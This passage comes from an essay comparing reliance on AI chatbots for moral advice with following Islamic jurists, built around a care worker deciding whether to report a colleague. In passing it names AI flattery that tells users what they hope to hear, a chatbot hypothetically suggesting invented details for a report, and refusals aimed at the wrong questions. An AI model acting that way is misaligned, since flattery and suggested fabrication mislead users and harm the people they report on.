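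The demand for probity applies to the developer, which may profit from pleasing users or, as Teng and colleagues fear, from advertising. A rule of probity would require the company to disclose who pays to influence the answers and what instructions it gives the system on moral questions. It would also count flattery as a fault. If the care worker writes that she would hate to get her friend into trouble, a flattering system will give her a reason to stay silent. She can partly protect herself by describing the situation without saying which answer she hopes for.

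The adviser should also say when it does not know, as Malik did. The chatbot cannot tell whether the colleague skipped his checks or made them and signed at the wrong time. It should say so, and explain how its advice would differ in each case. Researchers would have to test directly whether a system admits ignorance in the right cases, because one that often refuses to answer may be refusing the wrong questions.

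A company whose users have accounts could meet the mufti's duty to announce a change of mind more easily than a fatwa office that publishes online. If it discovered that its system had been misstating the law on reporting, it could write to everyone who had asked. But it would have to keep their questions, and many people would not want a company to store what they say about their friends. A public list of corrections would protect their privacy, but few users would think to check it.

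If the care worker sees another suspicious signature a month later, she has to decide whether to ask again. If the company has no duty to announce changes, Abu al-Tayyib's rule of asking again seems safer than al-Nawawi's assumption that the first answer still holds. A different answer may result only from different wording, so she should repeat the question in the same neutral terms. If the answers still conflict, she should treat that as a reason to ask a person.

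She is responsible for the rest. She has to report what she saw, not what she suspects, and she may have seen only that the corridor was empty when she looked. She also has to refuse advice she knows to be wrong. If the chatbot suggested adding a few details to make her report more convincing, she should refuse however well it had scored in tests, just as a believer must reject a scholar's claim that two daily prayers are enough.

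### Living and dead advisers

Takhshid asks whether relying on a language model is like following a mujtahid who has died, and leaves the question open. The answer seems to depend on the system, though this is also an inference, not a jurist's view.

A language model does not change after training unless someone trains it further, so a person who uses the same downloaded model for years is in much the same position as the follower of a dead jurist. If the law on reporting colleagues changes, the model will keep describing the old law. Unlike a dead jurist, it can respond to a new case or to a fact that the user points out, but what it says in one conversation does not change the model.

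Most people use a chatbot run by a company, which can replace or retrain the model without changing the chatbot's name. The care worker may therefore get a different answer next month and not know why. This is more like following a living jurist who changes his mind without telling anyone. Even that comparison may be too generous, because a jurist reconsiders a ruling when he has found a reason to, whereas retraining a model to sound friendlier might also change its moral advice without anyone considering the moral question.

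| System | Nearest comparison | Main worry | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that the user keeps unchanged | A dead jurist | It cannot reconsider | Check its answer against a current source |
| Chatbot that a company updates | A living jurist who does not announce his changes | Its advice changes without notice | Dated versions and public notice of changes |
| Unchanged model that searches the internet | A mufti who applies a dead founder's method to new facts | Its information is current, but its way of weighing it is not | Read the sources, and ask a person about the weighing |

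Al-Yazdi's reason for sending a dead marja's followers to a living jurist also applies to old AI models. Users can't rely on an old model's own assurance that its advice is still sound, so they need someone else to confirm it.

### Should the answer replace her own judgment?

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers two ways a user could treat an AI system that is more reliable than she is. She could let its output replace her own reasons. The argument for this is that if the system has a better track record than she does, mixing in her own opinion will make her less accurate. Or she could treat the output as one strong reason and weigh it along with her others, which is the approach Lange prefers.

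He objects to replacement partly because a system may fail to account for something the user knows, while its past success makes it look infallible. A system that gives a verdict without reasons also gives the user nothing to help develop their own judgment. For example, a doctor who always accepts a machine's diagnosis may lose the skill to notice when it is wrong.

Under Lange's account, the user withholds or reconsiders her deference in four situations:

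- The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making mistakes.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- She has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise she defers. In ordinary cases his view is therefore closer to replacement than the talk of weighing suggests.

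Lange does not discuss Islamic law, but most of his conditions have a counterpart there. The first resembles partial ijtihad, and the second resembles the rule that a follower must leave a guide once she suspects he lacks the necessary knowledge. The jurists are more practical about conflicting authorities, since under al-Ghazali's rule the questioner ends up following one of the two muftis. People can withhold belief on a theoretical question, but the care worker will either report her colleague or not.

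The jurists and Lange differ most over which objections a person may raise to the advice they receive. Most jurists let a follower object that the mufti had the facts wrong, but not that his argument was weak. Lange allows both objections. His approach seems better suited to moral advice, because the care worker has much more practice in judging right and wrong than the asthmatic has in judging legal analogies. But she may find an argument weak because she dislikes its conclusion, a danger al-Shatibi recognised.

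The jurists add two things that Lange's conditions do not cover: telling people when advice changes, and al-Ghazali's distinction between proof that one should act on an answer and proof that it is correct. The care worker could follow good advice to report her colleague and still be unsure that the advice was right. She would keep her own reasons and could return to them later, which avoids part of Lange's worry about replacement.

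Lange thinks that few current systems meet his requirements even in expert fields such as medical imaging, which are his subject. The requirements would be harder to meet on moral questions, because people don't agree on how to count a system's correct answers. By his standard, someone might be justified in deferring to a chatbot on reporting law, but hardly on what the care worker owes a friend.

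### Advice that makes the user think

Perhaps a moral adviser should help people see for themselves what is right instead of giving verdicts, as *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) argues. The paper distinguishes learning by deference from learning by inspiration. Sonja learns by deference if she takes Rahij's word that it is raining, and by inspiration if he points at the window and she sees the rain herself.

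Their main reason is that morality involves motives as well as correct choices. Someone who merely follows instructions may do the right thing without becoming a better person, and she is no more able to decide for herself if the adviser is unavailable. Relying on advice may even weaken her moral skills, as relying on satellite navigation weakens people's sense of direction. Landes and colleagues therefore favour a Socratic adviser, which questions users instead of telling them what to do. It might ask the care worker what she would want if her own mother lived in the home.

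This approach would remove some of the difficulties about qualifications, because people can learn from a source that knows nothing. In another of the paper's examples, Sonja finds an error in her statistics after Rahij makes a joke about them. A chatbot's question could likewise be useful even if the chatbot understands nothing and has no standing to give advice.

But Landes and colleagues admit that people can learn through inspiration only what they have the patience, knowledge and ability to work out. Al-Amidi's argument about hardship starts from the same limitation. If a resident may be lying unattended at three in the morning, the care worker needs to know whom to call, and questions about her values can wait. Questions can also lead someone to a conclusion, much as the short justifications in Venerina and colleagues' experiment did.

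Some people seem to want an adviser that makes them think. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. The first recommended the option that the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for different reasons. The third used the person's values to argue for the opposite option. Participants chose the third adviser most often, in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 31 and 29 per cent for the other two.

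The researchers used the questionnaire to infer which option each person favoured, so some participants may simply have agreed with the "opposite" advice. Their answers about how they would use an adviser are easier to interpret. For new tasks, they refused all three advisers in 12 per cent of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27 per cent when it would draft a message, and 38 per cent when it would act for them. Following a mufti is most like the first case, because the believer carries out the ruling herself.

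Anam (2025), in *Against Algorithmic Authority*, warns more strongly against relying on AI. He calls uncritical reliance on algorithms "digital taqlid" and recommends al-Ghazali's *tahqiq*, or personal verification through intellectual struggle, to counter it. He cites a survey in which office workers with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. The survey cannot establish cause and effect, but the worry is reasonable.

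Anam uses "taqlid" only for blind imitation, and describes the muqallid as waiting passively to repeat what an authority says. His warning applies to the users in *Who's in Charge?* who asked an AI's permission for everyday choices, but not to a follower who checks a scholar's reputation, supplies the facts and leaves him when she has reason to. If the care worker does the same with a chatbot, she is not practising digital taqlid in Anam's sense, even if she does not verify every step herself.

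### Where the comparison breaks down

The muftis in Cairo and Amman disagree about inhalers, but both accept the Qur'an and can criticise each other's analogies. The care worker and her chatbot may share no text or method. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) argues that models draw on so many sources that no particular community would recognise the force of their advice as adequate. It also cites Sachdeva and van Nuenen's finding that different models agree little on everyday dilemmas.

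The justification for deferring to AI is also weaker. Of al-Amidi's three arguments for following a mufti, only the one from hardship can persuade someone outside Islam. It has less force for moral advice because everyone already makes moral judgments, whereas few people have time to become jurists. One participant in Venerina and colleagues' study said that people are equally informed about morality because they all grew up in society.

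An adviser can partly make up for this by naming the standard it applies, as a muqallid who gives fatwas names his school. The standard might be the care home's code of conduct, a religious tradition or values the user has stated. Others can then check whether the adviser has applied it correctly. Naming a standard does not help a user who wants to know which standard is right.

It is also unclear who could vouch for a moral adviser. A jurist's reputation starts with other jurists, but moral philosophers disagree about basic principles and have no recognised authority over the public. Other language models are a poor check because they learn from much of the same text and may share the same faults. Professional bodies can test the factual and legal parts of the advice. For the rest, one possibility is to ask experienced care workers and residents' families whether the chatbot's answers leave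 out anything that matters. They could spot omissions even if they disagreed about the verdict.

Nobody answers personally for a chatbot's advice as a marja' does for his rulings. The care worker can take the chatbot's points to someone who can be blamed later for bad advice, such as her manager or a union representative. That person can also ask her questions and find out what the colleague says. She remains responsible for what she decides to report.

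Finally, a bad mufti misleads the people who consult him, and a mufti in the next town may correct him. A popular chatbot can give the same bad advice everywhere at once. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, and Maier and colleagues note that even small systematic differences in advice could change how much a whole population gives to charity. The £2.50 gap between their two advice groups may well be chance, but if it were real, it would add up to a lot of money.

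The tobacco fatwa of 1891 is a partial precedent for influence on this scale. But Twelvers can see that dozens of maraji' disagree, while a chatbot's users may never see another answer. Consulting a second system helps only if it does not share the first one's faults, so a person is often the better second opinion. One advantage of scale is that researchers can find a mistake that a chatbot repeats to thousands of people, and its developer can correct it for everyone who asks afterwards, whereas a village mufti's mistake may go unnoticed all his life. The correction would still come too late for a care worker who had already reported a friend for skipping checks that the friend had in fact made.
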